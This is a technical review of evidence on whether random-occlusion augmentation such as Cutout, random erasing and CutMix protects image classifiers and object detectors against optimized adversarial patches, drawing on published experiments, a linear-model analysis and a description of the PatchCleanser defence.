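| Trained on ready-made patches | The same patches | 0.162 | 0.392 | −0.230 |
| Trained on ready-made patches | Optimized for it | 0.588 | 0.392 | 0.196 |

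The patches caused the same share of extra misses in the first two detectors. The augmented detector's tiny advantage on patched images equals its advantage on clean images, so there is no sign that the augmentation protected it.

Much of the damage in this experiment came from covering part of the image. The patches took up 25% to 30% of it, far more than in most of the classifier tests. Patches of plain random noise had a success rate of 0.525 against the ordinary detector, 0.121 above its miss rate on clean images. Optimizing the patch content added only another 0.096. Training on occlusions should reduce at least the damage from covering, but Lee and colleagues' augmentation apparently reduced neither that nor the damage from the optimized content. They did not test the augmented detector on noise patches, and noise was only one of several augmentations, so the experiment is weaker evidence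 about a well-tuned version of random erasing.

### Ready-made optimized patches

Lee and colleagues also tried training on optimized patches. They pasted 50 saved patches onto training images so that half of the training set carried a patch. The success rate of those patches fell from 0.621 to 0.162. But when they ran the attack again on the newly trained detector, the new patches succeeded at a rate of 0.588, almost as high as the original rate.

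The figure of 0.162 is also hard to trust. It means the detector missed 16% of the objects when a patch covered a quarter of the image, but 39% on clean images. Its average precision, under a strict standard for how well the boxes must fit, was 0.755 with the patches and 0.468 without. Covering a large part of an image should not make objects easier to find. Perhaps the test with familiar patches also used images from the training set, and the detector had memorized some of the answers. Lee and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

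The result on fresh patches does not have this problem. By the strict measure, average precision under fresh patches was 0.300, compared with 0.263 for the ordinary detector under attack. This improvement is real but small, about the same size as the drop in extra misses from 0.217 to 0.196.

*DOEPatch* (2023) develops patches that work on several detectors at once. It likewise reports that detectors trained on its patches became strongly resistant to patches with similar features but remained unstable under unknown attacks.

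An optimized pattern alone does not make training effective. Ready-made patches take many hours of computation to produce, but they do not change with the detector's weights, so they have more in common with random occlusion than with adversarial patch training.

### Training that keeps optimizing

Li and colleagues' PBCAT method is a better measure of how well optimized training can protect a detector, because it updates its patches throughout training and they attacked every trained detector with full knowledge of the defence. The table gives the AP for people under AdvPatch for three detectors of different design. "Faint changes only" means training on the kind of whole-image changes that PBCAT uses alongside its patches, but without the patches.

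| Detector | Ordinary training | Faint changes only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.373 | 0.561 | 0.776 |
| FCOS | 0.539 | 0.299 | 0.580 |
| DN-DETR | 0.024 | 0.235 | 0.563 |

PBCAT gave the best result on every detector, but the gain over ordinary training ranged from 4 points on FCOS to 54 on DN-DETR. A defender cannot assume that the 40-point gain on Faster R-CNN will apply to another detector. On Faster R-CNN, PBCAT only slightly reduced the AP without patches, from 0.962 to 0.954.

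The advantage was smaller for detecting all 80 kinds of object in COCO. Li and colleagues put a patch on each object, covering 1% to 5% of its box, and optimized it for 200 steps. Against this attack, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 0.184 after ordinary training, 0.307 after training with faint changes only, and 0.378 after training with PBCAT.

PBCAT also helped against clothing with an adversarial pattern over its whole surface, which leaves much less of the person uncovered than a patch does. Against two such patterns, PBCAT raised the AP of Faster R-CNN from almost zero to 0.60 and 0.56. Training on PBCAT's square patches without the faint changes gave an AP of only 0.02 and 0.01.

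The protection from optimized training depended a good deal on its settings. Li and colleagues report an AP under AdvPatch of 0.776 when training kept the usual half of the small squares in each patch, 0.630 when it kept 70%, and 0.513 when it kept 30%. Enlarging the training patches beyond a certain size also made the detector less robust. Poor settings can therefore remove much of the benefit of optimized training, so a comparison with random occlusion would have to tune both methods.

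Li and colleagues did not make that comparison. None of their detectors trained on patches with random content. Even when they chose the small squares at random, they still optimized the pixels inside them. They also left out the YOLO family because no adversarially pre-trained feature-extracting network was available for its custom designs. Strack and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both ran their tests on YOLO detectors.

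Zheng and colleagues' benchmark also lacks a defence that simply trains the detector on randomly filled patches. Two of its eleven defences offer mathematical guarantees, and the other nine find or suppress suspicious regions, then pass the cleaned image to an ordinary detector. The strongest defence raised the average AP for people from 0.31 to about 0.77 against the standard attacks. That is roughly the level Strack and colleagues report for POD, but the benchmark used colour images and different detectors. Of these studies, only Strack and colleagues' infrared experiment directly compares random and optimized training patches on a detector.

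## Does it work better against patches that were not optimized for the model?

Random occlusion probably works better against transferred patches, because more of their effect comes from simply covering part of the image. However, no study appears to have isolated this benefit for Cutout or random erasing on an image classifier, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Covering and pattern

Testing a plain patch of the same size in the same place separates the effect of covering part of the image from the effect of the patch's pattern:

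> total drop in accuracy = (no patch − plain patch) + (plain patch − optimized patch)

The first bracket is the loss from covering part of the image, which random occlusion trains a network to withstand. In the vein-recognition benchmark AGVBench, Li and colleagues masked up to half of each test image. Networks trained with Cutout or CutMix stayed stable, while those trained with most other augmentations got worse quickly.

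The second bracket is the loss from the pattern. For a transferred patch, this loss depends on the extent to which the two networks respond to the same features.

The patch's pattern matters most when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. *PatchAttack* points out that plain-coloured patches remove information without adding any. Its attack forced the chosen wrong class on about 27% of ImageNet images when it could use only plain rectangles, which covered 17% of the image on average. With textured patches covering about 10%, it succeeded on nearly every image.

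A patch optimized on one network often loses most of its effect on another. In the same work, patches optimized on the classifier VGG19, each covering about 9% of the image, cut its accuracy to 0.2%. Accuracy on four other networks fell by only 10 to 16 percentage points, to between 56% and 65%. The patches made VGG19 predict the target class 98% of the time, but the other networks did so less than 2% of the time.

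*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) tested seven segmentation networks on street scenes and included a patch of random noise as a control. Segmentation networks label every pixel of an image. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1.

| Network | Noise patch | Patches optimized on the other six networks | Patch optimized on this network |
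|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.898–0.900 | 0.791 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.684 | 0.684–0.686 | 0.299 |
| SegFormer | 0.812 | 0.810–0.811 | 0.449 |

The transferred patches did no more damage than noise, so the second bracket was close to zero. A defence that handled covering perfectly would therefore have prevented almost all of the damage.

### ImageNet-Patch

The patches in ImageNet-Patch are a harder test because Pintor and colleagues optimized each one on three networks at once, which favours patterns that work on many networks. They applied the ten patches to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with random shifts and rotations, and tested 127 networks. They give separate figures for 15 of the networks, including the nine below. The last column is the share of images the network assigned to the patch's target class.

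| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patches | Drop in points | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | | | | |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 22.8 | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 19.6 | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 28.4 | 10.6% |
| **Adversarial training** | | | | |
| ResNet-50, first version | 62.5% | 49.5% | 13.0 | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, second version | 64.1% | 48.6% | 15.5 | 0.3% |
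| ResNet-50, third version | 53.5% | 38.5% | 15.0 | 0.3% |
| **Augmentation group** | | | | |
| Anti-aliased network | 56.6% | 19.1% | 37.5 | 9.3% |
| DeepAugment network | 76.9% | 63.2% | 13.7 | 2.0% |
| Rotation-trained network | 68.4% | 49.5% | 18.9 | 3.6% |

The adversarially trained networks were trained on faint changes to the whole image, not on patches. The patches reduced their accuracy less than that of the standard networks and almost never made them give the attacker's chosen answer. But they were less accurate on clean images to begin with, so the two groups were about equally accurate on patched images.

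None of the three networks in the augmentation group used an occlusion augmentation. Pintor and colleagues took them from the collection in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), whose model list describes each kind of network. One uses anti-aliasing, which changes how a network shrinks its internal feature maps, so it is a change of architecture, not an augmentation. Another uses DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through altered image-processing networks. The third was trained on rotated images.

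Pintor and colleagues conclude that data augmentation does not generally improve robustness to adversarial patches. Three such different networks are weak evidence for that conclusion and no evidence about Cutout. The test of 127 networks drew on a collection that includes a ResNet-50 trained with Cutout and several networks trained with CutMix, but Pintor and colleagues report no separate results for these. The patches and code are public, so comparing these networks' robustness would take little computation.

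Differences in architecture may explain some of the spread within the group. Of the architectures with an anti-aliased version in the collection, only AlexNet has a clean accuracy near 57%, so the anti-aliased network is probably an AlexNet. AlexNet was one of the three networks used to optimize the patches, which would explain the drop of 37.5 points.

All the rotation-trained networks in the collection are ResNet18s, an architecture also used to optimize the patches. The ordinary ResNet18 fell to 28.9% accuracy, while the rotation-trained one kept 49.5%. Training on rotations may have helped, but any ResNet18 with different weights might also have done better than the exact copy the attacker used.

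If Cutout is tested on patches transferred from the ordinary network, any retrained network may look more robust, even without Cutout. A fair test would compare the Cutout network with another ordinary network that the attacker had not used. If Strack and colleagues reused patches optimized on the ordinary detector, some of the apparent gain from random patches in their infrared results might also have come from retraining alone.

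Transferred patches can also make an architecture look much safer than it is. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied the same ten patches to ten classifiers. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9% for a ResNet-50, but only from 85.1% to 82.7% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. But when Gu and colleagues optimized four small patches against two other vision transformers, both models failed on essentially every image.

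### An architecture designed to tolerate occlusion

Compositional networks, or CompNets, have a built-in way of dealing with covered regions. A standard network first turns the image into a grid of local features. At each position in the grid, the CompNet then compares two explanations:

- an object model, which gives the probability of the feature at that position for a given class
- an occluder model, which gives its probability for content that is not part of the object, and which the CompNet learns from random natural images without any of the objects

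The CompNet leaves a position out of the classification when the occluder model fits it better than the object model does. For example, an adversarial patch on a car door doesn't look like a car door, so the network can ignore it and rely on the wheels and windows.

Cosgrove and colleagues compared a CompNet, trained without adversarial patches, with an ordinary VGG16 and a VGG16 trained on adversarial patches. The CompNet also used VGG16 features, and all three were at least 96% accurate on clean PASCAL3D+ images. The table shows the share of each network's correctly classified images that Texture PatchAttack caused it to misclassify.

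| Patches and total area | Ordinary VGG16 | Adversarially trained VGG16 | CompNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, 1% | 33.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% |
| One patch, 10% | 91.6% | 34.2% | 7.8% |
| One patch, 50% | 100.0% | 96.1% | 71.8% |
| Four patches, 10% | 95.4% | 79.5% | 24.9% |
| Eight patches, 10% | 94.1% | 95.7% | 49.2% |

The CompNet did best in every row. With eight patches, adversarial patch training gave no protection, while the CompNet resisted about half of the attacks.

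Much of this advantage disappeared on road signs when Cosgrove and colleagues raised the CompNet's low clean accuracy to 93.0%. They did this by making its features more specific to each class and using an ordinary network whenever that network was confident. These changes also raised the success rate of one textured patch from 23.7% to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% against the adversarially trained network.

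These results show that tolerating occlusion can help against patches as long as the network can find and discard the covered region, but they don't show that Cutout gives a network this ability. Cutout changes only the training images, so a standard classifier trained with it still has no separate step for discarding a region. Cosgrove and colleagues did not test a network trained with Cutout, and they mention earlier work that found limits to how much augmentation helps with occlusion.

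Their attacks, Texture PatchAttack and Sparse-RS, both rely on the target network's outputs, so they were also not transferred patches. People call both query attacks and transferred patches "black-box", but an attacker who gets feedback from the target has a large advantage over one who gets none. Neither attack uses gradients, so the results do not show how a CompNet would do in a white-box test.

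Bai and colleagues also used Texture PatchAttack, and their CutMix result is closer to a test of random occlusion, although CutMix mixes labels as well. Their ResNet-50, trained without strong augmentation, was 28 points less accurate under attack than DeiT-small, a vision transformer trained with CutMix. Adding CutMix alone to the ResNet-50's training closed the gap, so the transformer's apparent advantage came largely from its training.

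### Cutout in a system that recognizes patched images

*The Unseen Adversaries* tests Cutout, but it trains a system to detect whether a picture contains an adversarial patch, not to name the object in the picture. The system's accuracy is the share of pictures it correctly classifies as "clean" or "patched".

Kumar and Agarwal built it from a vision transformer, which turns each image into a list of features, and a simple classifier that sorts images by those features. They trained the classifier on clean images and on images carrying one of the ten ImageNet-Patch patches, then tested it on the other nine. In a second test, they added noise to the images. They also repeated the training with several common augmentations.

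| Training | Unseen patches | Unseen patches and noise |
|---|---|---|
| No extra augmentation | 85% | 80% |
| Cutout | 83% | 81% |
| RandAugment | 86% | 78% |
| Strong changes of colour and geometry | 86% | 81% |

Cutout made little difference to accuracy, which was two points lower in the first test and one point higher in the second. Without extra augmentation, accuracy varied across test patches with a standard deviation of about eight points, so gaps this small are weak evidence for any ranking.

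Kumar and Agarwal also tried adding random noise to the training images. They report that accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.8% and conclude that the noise did not help. The two figures may not be comparable, because the second seems to have been measured on noisy test images. Accuracy on such images was 80% without noise in training, so the training noise probably made almost no difference.

Even a clear gain from Cutout would have been hard to interpret. Blank squares on clean images could teach the system that covering part of an image does not by itself make it "patched", but a blank square could also hide the adversarial patch in a training image still labeled "patched". Neither effect would show whether Cutout helps a classifier name the object correctly.

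The unseen patches also had much in common with the one used in training. All ten came from the same procedure and the same three networks, and differed mainly in their target class. The system was still less accurate on the unseen ones than on the training patch, which it recognized with about 97% accuracy. Kumar and Agarwal warn that high scores on familiar patches can give a false sense of security. They did not optimize any patches to evade the system itself.

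### Attackers who can query or copy the model

Tests with transferred patches help estimate the risk from an attacker who reuses an existing patch, such as one downloaded from ImageNet-Patch and printed. Training on random occlusions is a reasonable precaution against this attacker. It should reduce the damage the patch does by covering part of the image, but it may not reduce the damage from any effect of the patch's pattern that transfers to the model.

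An attacker who can query the deployed model is much more dangerous. In *PatchAttack*, textured patches covering an average of about 3% of the image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%, using fewer than 1,000 queries per image. Even hiding less than 7% of the image behind plain grey rectangles reduced accuracy to zero when the attacker used nearly 10,000 queries to choose the rectangles' size and position for each image.

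Keeping the weights secret and blocking repeated queries would not stop an attacker who can train a similar model. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) found that patches optimized on an object detector transferred well to retrained copies of it. Patches made for YOLO detectors also worked on Faster R-CNN, but patches made for Faster R-CNN had little effect on YOLO detectors. An attacker who knew that a defender had used Cutout could presumably train a copy with Cutout too.

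Attackers can also design patches to transfer to other models. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attacks models that control robots from camera images and instructions. Its method optimizes the patch on a substitute model while adding faint changes to the image that counteract the patch. The patch then has to rely on features that are harder to disturb, which other models are more likely to share.

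A good score against existing patches can therefore fall sharply when the attacker makes new ones, as happened with the detector that Lee and colleagues trained on ready-made patches. Pintor and colleagues recommend their own ImageNet-Patch only as a quick first check, because attacking the target model directly measures its robustness more accurately.

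## Why does practice on random occlusions not carry over to optimized patches?

A patch hides evidence for the correct answer, and its own pixels can add evidence for a wrong one. Random occlusion mainly trains a network to cope with missing evidence. An optimized patch works mostly by adding false evidence, and random content almost never supplies false evidence that strong.

### Missing evidence and false evidence

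Suppose a network computes a score that is positive when its answer is correct. As a simplification, the score of a patched image has two parts:

> score = evidence from the uncovered part + evidence from the patch

A blank square contributes roughly nothing to the network's decision, so the network is right as long as the rest of the image favours the correct answer. An optimized patch contributes strong evidence against that answer, which the rest of the image has to outweigh. Training with blank squares can strengthen the uncovered part's contribution, for example by teaching the network to recognize a car from its wheels as well as its doors, but it doesn't limit the patch's contribution.

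A network that copes very well with missing evidence can still be easily fooled by false evidence. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues blanked out random tiles of ImageNet photographs. With half of the tiles blank, the vision transformer DeiT-small was still 70% accurate, while a ResNet-50 of similar size was 0.1% accurate. With 90% of the tiles blank, the larger DeiT-base was 37% accurate. Yet in tests by Gu and colleagues, four optimized tiles covering 2% of the image fooled DeiT-small on essentially every image. DeiT's tolerance of blank tiles may come partly from practice, since its usual training recipe includes random erasing.

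A patch's false evidence also competes with the image's evidence for the correct class. Kumar and Agarwal added noise to whole images that already carried the ready-made ImageNet-Patch patches, and the patches' success rate rose. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 3.4% with Gaussian noise and to 1.6% with impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels drastically. Noise causes errors by itself, so the accuracy figures alone are weak evidence of this competition. The higher success rate is consistent with noise weakening the evidence for the correct class and leaving the patch with less to overcome.

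### A linear example

A simple calculation shows how far apart random and optimized content can be. It is an illustration, not a measurement of a real network.

An 8 × 8 colour patch has 192 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and each value in the patch has a weight of +w or −w. Suppose also that the score is 20w when the patch is mid-grey, with every value at 0.5, and that this 20w is the margin a patch has to overcome.

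If the values are uniformly random, each has variance 1/12 and adds w²/12 to the variance of the score. The 192 values together add 16w², so the standard deviation of their combined effect is 4w. Some values raise the score and others lower it, so most of their effects cancel.

An attacker who knows the weights sets a value to 0 where the weight is +w and to 1 where it is −w. Each value then lowers the score by w/2. None of these changes cancel, so the score falls by 96w in total, or 24 standard deviations.

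The margin of 20w is five standard deviations, so random content flips the answer in about three of every ten million draws. The optimized patch exceeds the margin nearly fivefold. Rao and colleagues trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes, or ten million training images in total. If every image had this margin and carried a random patch, about three patches in the whole run would cause an error.

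For any set of weights, the ratio between the worst change and the standard deviation is

> (‖w‖₁ / 2) ÷ (‖w‖₂ / √12) = √3 · ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

Here w is the full list of weights, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. When all n weights have the same size, the ratio is √(3n), which is 24 for an 8 × 8 colour patch and 48 for a 16 × 16 one, so the gap grows with patch size. When only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is only 1.7, and random draws often come close to the worst case.

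### What each kind of training penalizes

The same model shows what a network can learn from each kind of patch. Let s be the score with a mid-grey patch and t the score that training aims for. With squared loss and uniformly random content, the average loss is

> average of (score − t)² = (s − t)² + ‖w‖₂² / 12

The random deviations average to zero, so only their variance remains. Training on noise therefore penalizes large weights, adding 16w² to the loss in the example.

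Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved more generally that for any smooth network trained with squared loss, adding noise to the inputs has the same effect as penalizing the squared gradient of the output with respect to the inputs. The proof requires noise that is small, averages zero and is independent from one input to the next. In a linear model, the result also holds for large noise because the gradient is the same everywhere.

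Worst-case content lowers the score from s to s − ‖w‖₁/2. In the example, the margin falls from 20w to −76w, so the network misclassifies the image badly and the loss produces a large gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the same kind of term for faint changes to the whole image. They noted that, unlike an ordinary weight penalty, this term acts through the margin, so it can fade once the model classifies the worst case confidently.

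A constant fill adds neither term. The patch has the same content every time, so the loss does not depend on how much the score would change if the content were different.

| Training content | Effect on training | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | No penalty on the response to content | 0 |
| Uniform noise | Adds ‖w‖₂²/12 to the squared loss | 16w² |
| Worst case | Lowers the margin by ‖w‖₁/2 | 96w |

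The last column mixes a squared loss with a change in score, so its entries are not on one scale.

Training with blank squares discourages a network from depending on what a region normally shows, but a region can contribute little on ordinary images and still have large weights. If half of the region's 192 weights are +w and half are −w, a plain grey region contributes zero, and covering it with a blank square changes almost nothing. An optimized patch in the same place still changes the score by 96w compared with mid-grey.

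Noise pushes the weights in a useful direction, because ‖w‖₁ can never exceed √n · ‖w‖₂, but the push is weak. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero when the network is confidently right, so the push fades once the network stays confident despite random patches.

### Theory and a controlled test

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied the same gap for changes to the whole image. *Robustness of classifiers* compares the shortest change that flips a network's answer with the change needed in a random direction. When the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the image, the random change has to be about √d times as long, where d is the number of pixel values in the image. For a typical ImageNet photograph, that is a factor of nearly 400.

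Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who is limited to a random subspace (the combinations of m randomly chosen directions) but picks the best change within it. The factor is then √(d/m), so an attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one. They checked this on 1,000 images per network. At 1%, the average length was 1.04 times the prediction for VGG-19 and 1.10 times for a small CIFAR-10 network.

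A patch restricts an attacker in a similar way. An 8 × 8 patch controls 192 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the formula gives a factor of only 4. This is a rough guide, because neighbouring pixels are not a random subspace. But Fawzi and colleagues also fooled a network with a faint pattern built from printed words, so such an attack can work in a subspace that is not random.

The linear example uses noise with a limited range instead of a limited length. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) covered this case in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* and found that the gap is proportional to ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constants. For a deep network with a nearly flat boundary, the gradient at the nearest boundary point replaces w.

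A controlled experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues is consistent with the theory. They trained a network on handwritten digits from MNIST in four ways and tested each version with FGSM, the one-step attack, which could change each pixel by 0.25.

| Training | Error under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Each pixel randomly raised or lowered by 0.25 | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% |
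| FGSM changes | 17.9% |

The second row is the most informative because the noise and FGSM both raise or lower each pixel by 0.25, and differ only in whether the network's gradient determines the signs. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, and that it often makes an image no harder to classify. The test used faint changes and a weak attack, so it supports the mechanism but does not measure the gap for patches.

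Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) seem to suggest the opposite. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, they argue that adversarial errors and errors in random noise are two forms of the same phenomenon, so robustness to both should improve together.

The linear model is partly consistent with this, since a larger margin relative to the weights helps against both random and optimized patches. However, a margin of 20w almost eliminates errors from random patches, while stopping the optimized patch requires a margin above 96w. Between those two values, a test with random patches would show almost no errors, but every optimized patch would still succeed.

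### Where deep networks differ

In a linear model, the gradient of the output is the same whatever the patch contains, so one gradient step finds the worst patch. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the patch, and an attacker may need hundreds of steps. Training can make this search harder without removing the harmful patches. That would explain why random occlusion looked useful when Rao and colleagues tested it with short attacks but almost useless when they ran longer ones.

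Deep networks also have more ways to resist a patch than linear models do. A linear model can limit a patch's effect only by shrinking its weights, which also weakens its response to real objects. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer can, in principle, keep its output constant around each training image and still separate the classes. A deep network might therefore learn to limit the influence of one strange region without weakening its response to real objects much.

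This may partly explain why adversarial patch training did not reduce clean accuracy in Rao and colleagues' experiments. Their own explanation is that patched images are so unlike clean ones that training on them does not interfere with ordinary recognition.

Bishop's result is also less exact here, because a patch of full-range noise is not a small change. A deep network might learn to recognize noisy squares and ignore them, which the linear model cannot do. This would help against other noisy squares, but an attacker could choose a pattern that the network does not recognize. Networks trained with Cutout also stayed sensitive to fine-grained noise in the frequency tests described earlier, which is another reason to doubt that the training carries over to optimized patches.

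### The reversed ranking of transformers and ResNets

If handling missing evidence and ignoring false evidence are separate abilities, one network could be better than another at the first but worse at the second. Gu and colleagues found this in the comparison described earlier, which paired each vision transformer with a ResNet of roughly similar accuracy.

For the natural damage, they took 10,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly. They picked random tiles from the 196 in each image and applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at the highest severity. For the attack, they optimized the content of a single tile. The last three columns give the share of images that each network then misclassified.

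| Network | Clean accuracy | 96 damaged tiles | 160 damaged tiles | One optimized tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 18.2% | 43.4% | 30.6% |
| DeiT-small | 79.9% | 7.4% | 22.1% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.4% | 31.6% | 56.4% | 39.4% |
| DeiT-tiny | 72.2% | 14.6% | 35.8% | 63.3% |

Both transformers did better than their ResNet counterparts on naturally damaged tiles but worse on optimized ones. One optimized tile fooled DeiT-small more often than severe damage to all 196 tiles, which caused errors on 38.9% of images. Ranking the networks by their resistance to natural damage would therefore have placed the transformers above ResNets that were better at resisting patches.

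Gu and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention. In each layer, a transformer updates its description of a tile by taking a weighted average of the descriptions of all tiles:

> new description = Σⱼ αⱼ × xⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(Zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Zₖ)

The score Zⱼ measures how relevant tile j appears, and αⱼ is the tile's share of the attention. A damaged tile tends to get a low share, which limits its effect on the network's output. But an attacker can optimize a tile to get a high score.

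Because attention depends exponentially on the scores, one tile with a higher score can take most of the attention from the rest of the picture. Suppose, as another illustration, that the average runs over 197 inputs, the 196 tiles and one summary input. If all scores are equal, each input gets about 0.5% of the attention. If one tile's score is 5 higher than the others, its share rises to 43%, and if it is 10 higher, to 99%.

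Several tests support the explanation. Gu and colleagues divided all the scores by a number slightly above 1, which makes the shares more even. In the illustration, dividing by 1.3 cuts the 43% share to 19%. On the real transformers, this reduced the attack's success and hardly affected clean accuracy. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to small neighbourhoods, were about as robust as ResNets. So was MLP-Mixer, which divides images into tiles but has no attention.

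Gu and colleagues measured attention by using gradients to estimate how much each region influenced the answer. The optimized tile covered 0.5% of the image and accounted for 2.0% of the total gradient in DeiT-small and 0.4% in ResNet-50. In the transformer, the tile's share of the gradient was about four times its share of the image area, but most of the gradient was still elsewhere.

Attacks can also succeed on models without attention. Four optimized tiles fooled ResNet-50, which has none, on 87% of images. Attention may explain why the transformers were more vulnerable, but the weakness to false evidence is not limited to them.

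The test also favoured the ResNets somewhat, because Gu and colleagues aligned the patches with the transformers' tiles. When they placed the patches at random, the success rate against DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. The transformer was still the more vulnerable network, so alignment explains only part of the difference.

### Richer random content

Flat colours and uniform noise are crude substitutes for an adversarial patch, and more varied random content might narrow the gap. The linear model partly supports this. If each of the 192 values is randomly set to 0 or 1 instead of drawn uniformly between them, the standard deviation rises from 4w to 6.9w. Random content then overcomes the margin of 20w about twice in a thousand draws instead of three times in ten million. The network gets far more practice with harmful patches, but the worst patch is still 14 standard deviations from the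 mean.

Content can also be richer because its pixels vary together, as they do in photographs. Franceschi and colleagues showed that the gap between random and worst-case noise depends on how the pixels vary together, and is much smaller when the noise varies mostly in the directions to which the classifier responds. Pieces of other photographs contain edges and textures that a classifier uses, so they may supply more false evidence than noise does. This may partly explain CutMix's large gain on ImageNet, but CutMix also changes the labels, and no white-box test has confirmed the gain.

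The best evidence for the objection comes from infrared detectors. In *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, a detector with a patch class resisted the finely textured AdvPatch much better when trained on noise and inverted pixels than when trained on blank squares. The linear model predicts that order because noise, unlike a constant fill, penalizes the response to content.

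Random patches can also easily imitate HCB, the infrared attack with nine warm or cold cells. In a linear model with equal weights, the effect of its worst pattern is only three standard deviations from the average, and one random draw in 512 produces that pattern exactly. With one random nine-cell patch per image, the roughly 58,000 images of the infrared training run would include the worst pattern more than 100 times.

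Strack and colleagues note that the HCB attack did only slightly more damage than random noise to the detectors trained with random patches. They conclude that most of the remaining errors came from the patches hiding the body, and that existing infrared attacks are weaker than researchers had believed.

A printed colour patch gives an attacker far more freedom. An 8 × 8 patch has 192 colour values, and even if each could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possible patterns. Better random content can make harmful patterns more common in training, but no training run can sample more than a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

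### Position

Random sampling works much better for a patch's position than for its content. Under Rao and colleagues' rules, an 8 × 8 patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 336 possible positions that avoid the centre. Over 200 training passes, random occlusion can sample many of them on every image.

Optimizing a patch's content can be enough to defeat a network trained with random occlusion, though position matters more on some datasets. Rao and colleagues attacked networks trained this way with a patch fixed near the top left corner, optimizing only its content. On CIFAR-10, this gave a robust test error of 94.5%, which rose to 99.9% when the patch could start anywhere and move. On road signs, the error was 6.7% with the fixed patch, 69.2% with random starting positions and 79.9% when the patch could also move.

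Some networks are also more vulnerable to patches in certain parts of the image. Gu and colleagues optimized a patch at each of the 196 tile positions. The success rate against ResNet-50 ranged from 9% in one corner to 48% near the centre, and against DeiT-small from 42% to 78% with no clear pattern. ResNet-18 was still most vulnerable near the centre on photographs with objects in the corners, so the cause seems to be the network. Randomly placed occlusions therefore give a ResNet a lot of practice at positions where an attacker would gain little.

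A patch's content also has to match its position. When Gu and colleagues shifted finished patches by one pixel, the patches' success rate fell below 0.3% on both ResNet-50 and DeiT-small. The linear example suggests that this happens because the shifted values no longer line up with the signs of the weights, so the patch acts much like random content. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that such exact alignment is unrealistic in the physical world. An attacker can avoid the need for it by optimizing one patch over many positions, as Brown and colleagues did with their sticker.

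### Optimizing again after training

An attacker can also wait until training has finished and compute a new patch for the final weights. In the linear example, suppose training changes the sign of 77 of the 192 weights and leaves their sizes alone. The old patch then pushes the score the wrong way with 115 values and the right way with 77, for a total effect of (115 − 77) × w/2 = 19w. This is just below the margin of 20w, so the old patch no longer changes the prediction. A new patch matched to the new signs still has an effect of 96w.

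A network can therefore learn to resist a saved patch without becoming less sensitive to patches in general. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a detector on patches optimized in advance. The training cut the success rate of random-noise patches from 0.525 to 0.178, while newly optimized patches succeeded almost as often as before. The 0.178 is probably an underestimate, as is the rate for familiar patches, but the detector does seem to have become much better at handling covered objects.

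Unlike random occlusion, adversarial patch training counters this by computing new patches in response to changes in the weights, so changing a few signs is not enough to keep the loss low.

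## What does random occlusion add to other defences?

If another part of a defence covers an optimized patch, the patch can no longer mislead the network, which then only has to recognize a partly hidden object. Cutout trains the network to do this, so it can make such defences much more robust.

### How PatchCleanser works

PatchCleanser, the certified defence by Xiang and colleagues, covers parts of an image when the classifier is in use. It works with any classifier. The defender must estimate the patch's maximum size but does not need to know its position or content.

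The defender first chooses a set of square masks. For an image n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k masks per row, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m are

> s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉
>
> m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image. With six masks per row, s is 33 and m is 64, so the first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the next covers pixels 33 to 96. A patch that starts at pixel 32 or earlier fits inside the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 fits inside the next. Using the same spacing vertically gives 36 masks, and at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is.

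PatchCleanser then classifies an image in up to two rounds:

1. Cover the image with each of the 36 masks in turn and classify the results. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, note the most common label and take each mask that gave a different one. Leave that mask on the image, add each of the 36 masks on top, and classify the results. If all 36 answers agree, return their label.
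3. If no mask passes step 2, return the most common label from step 1.

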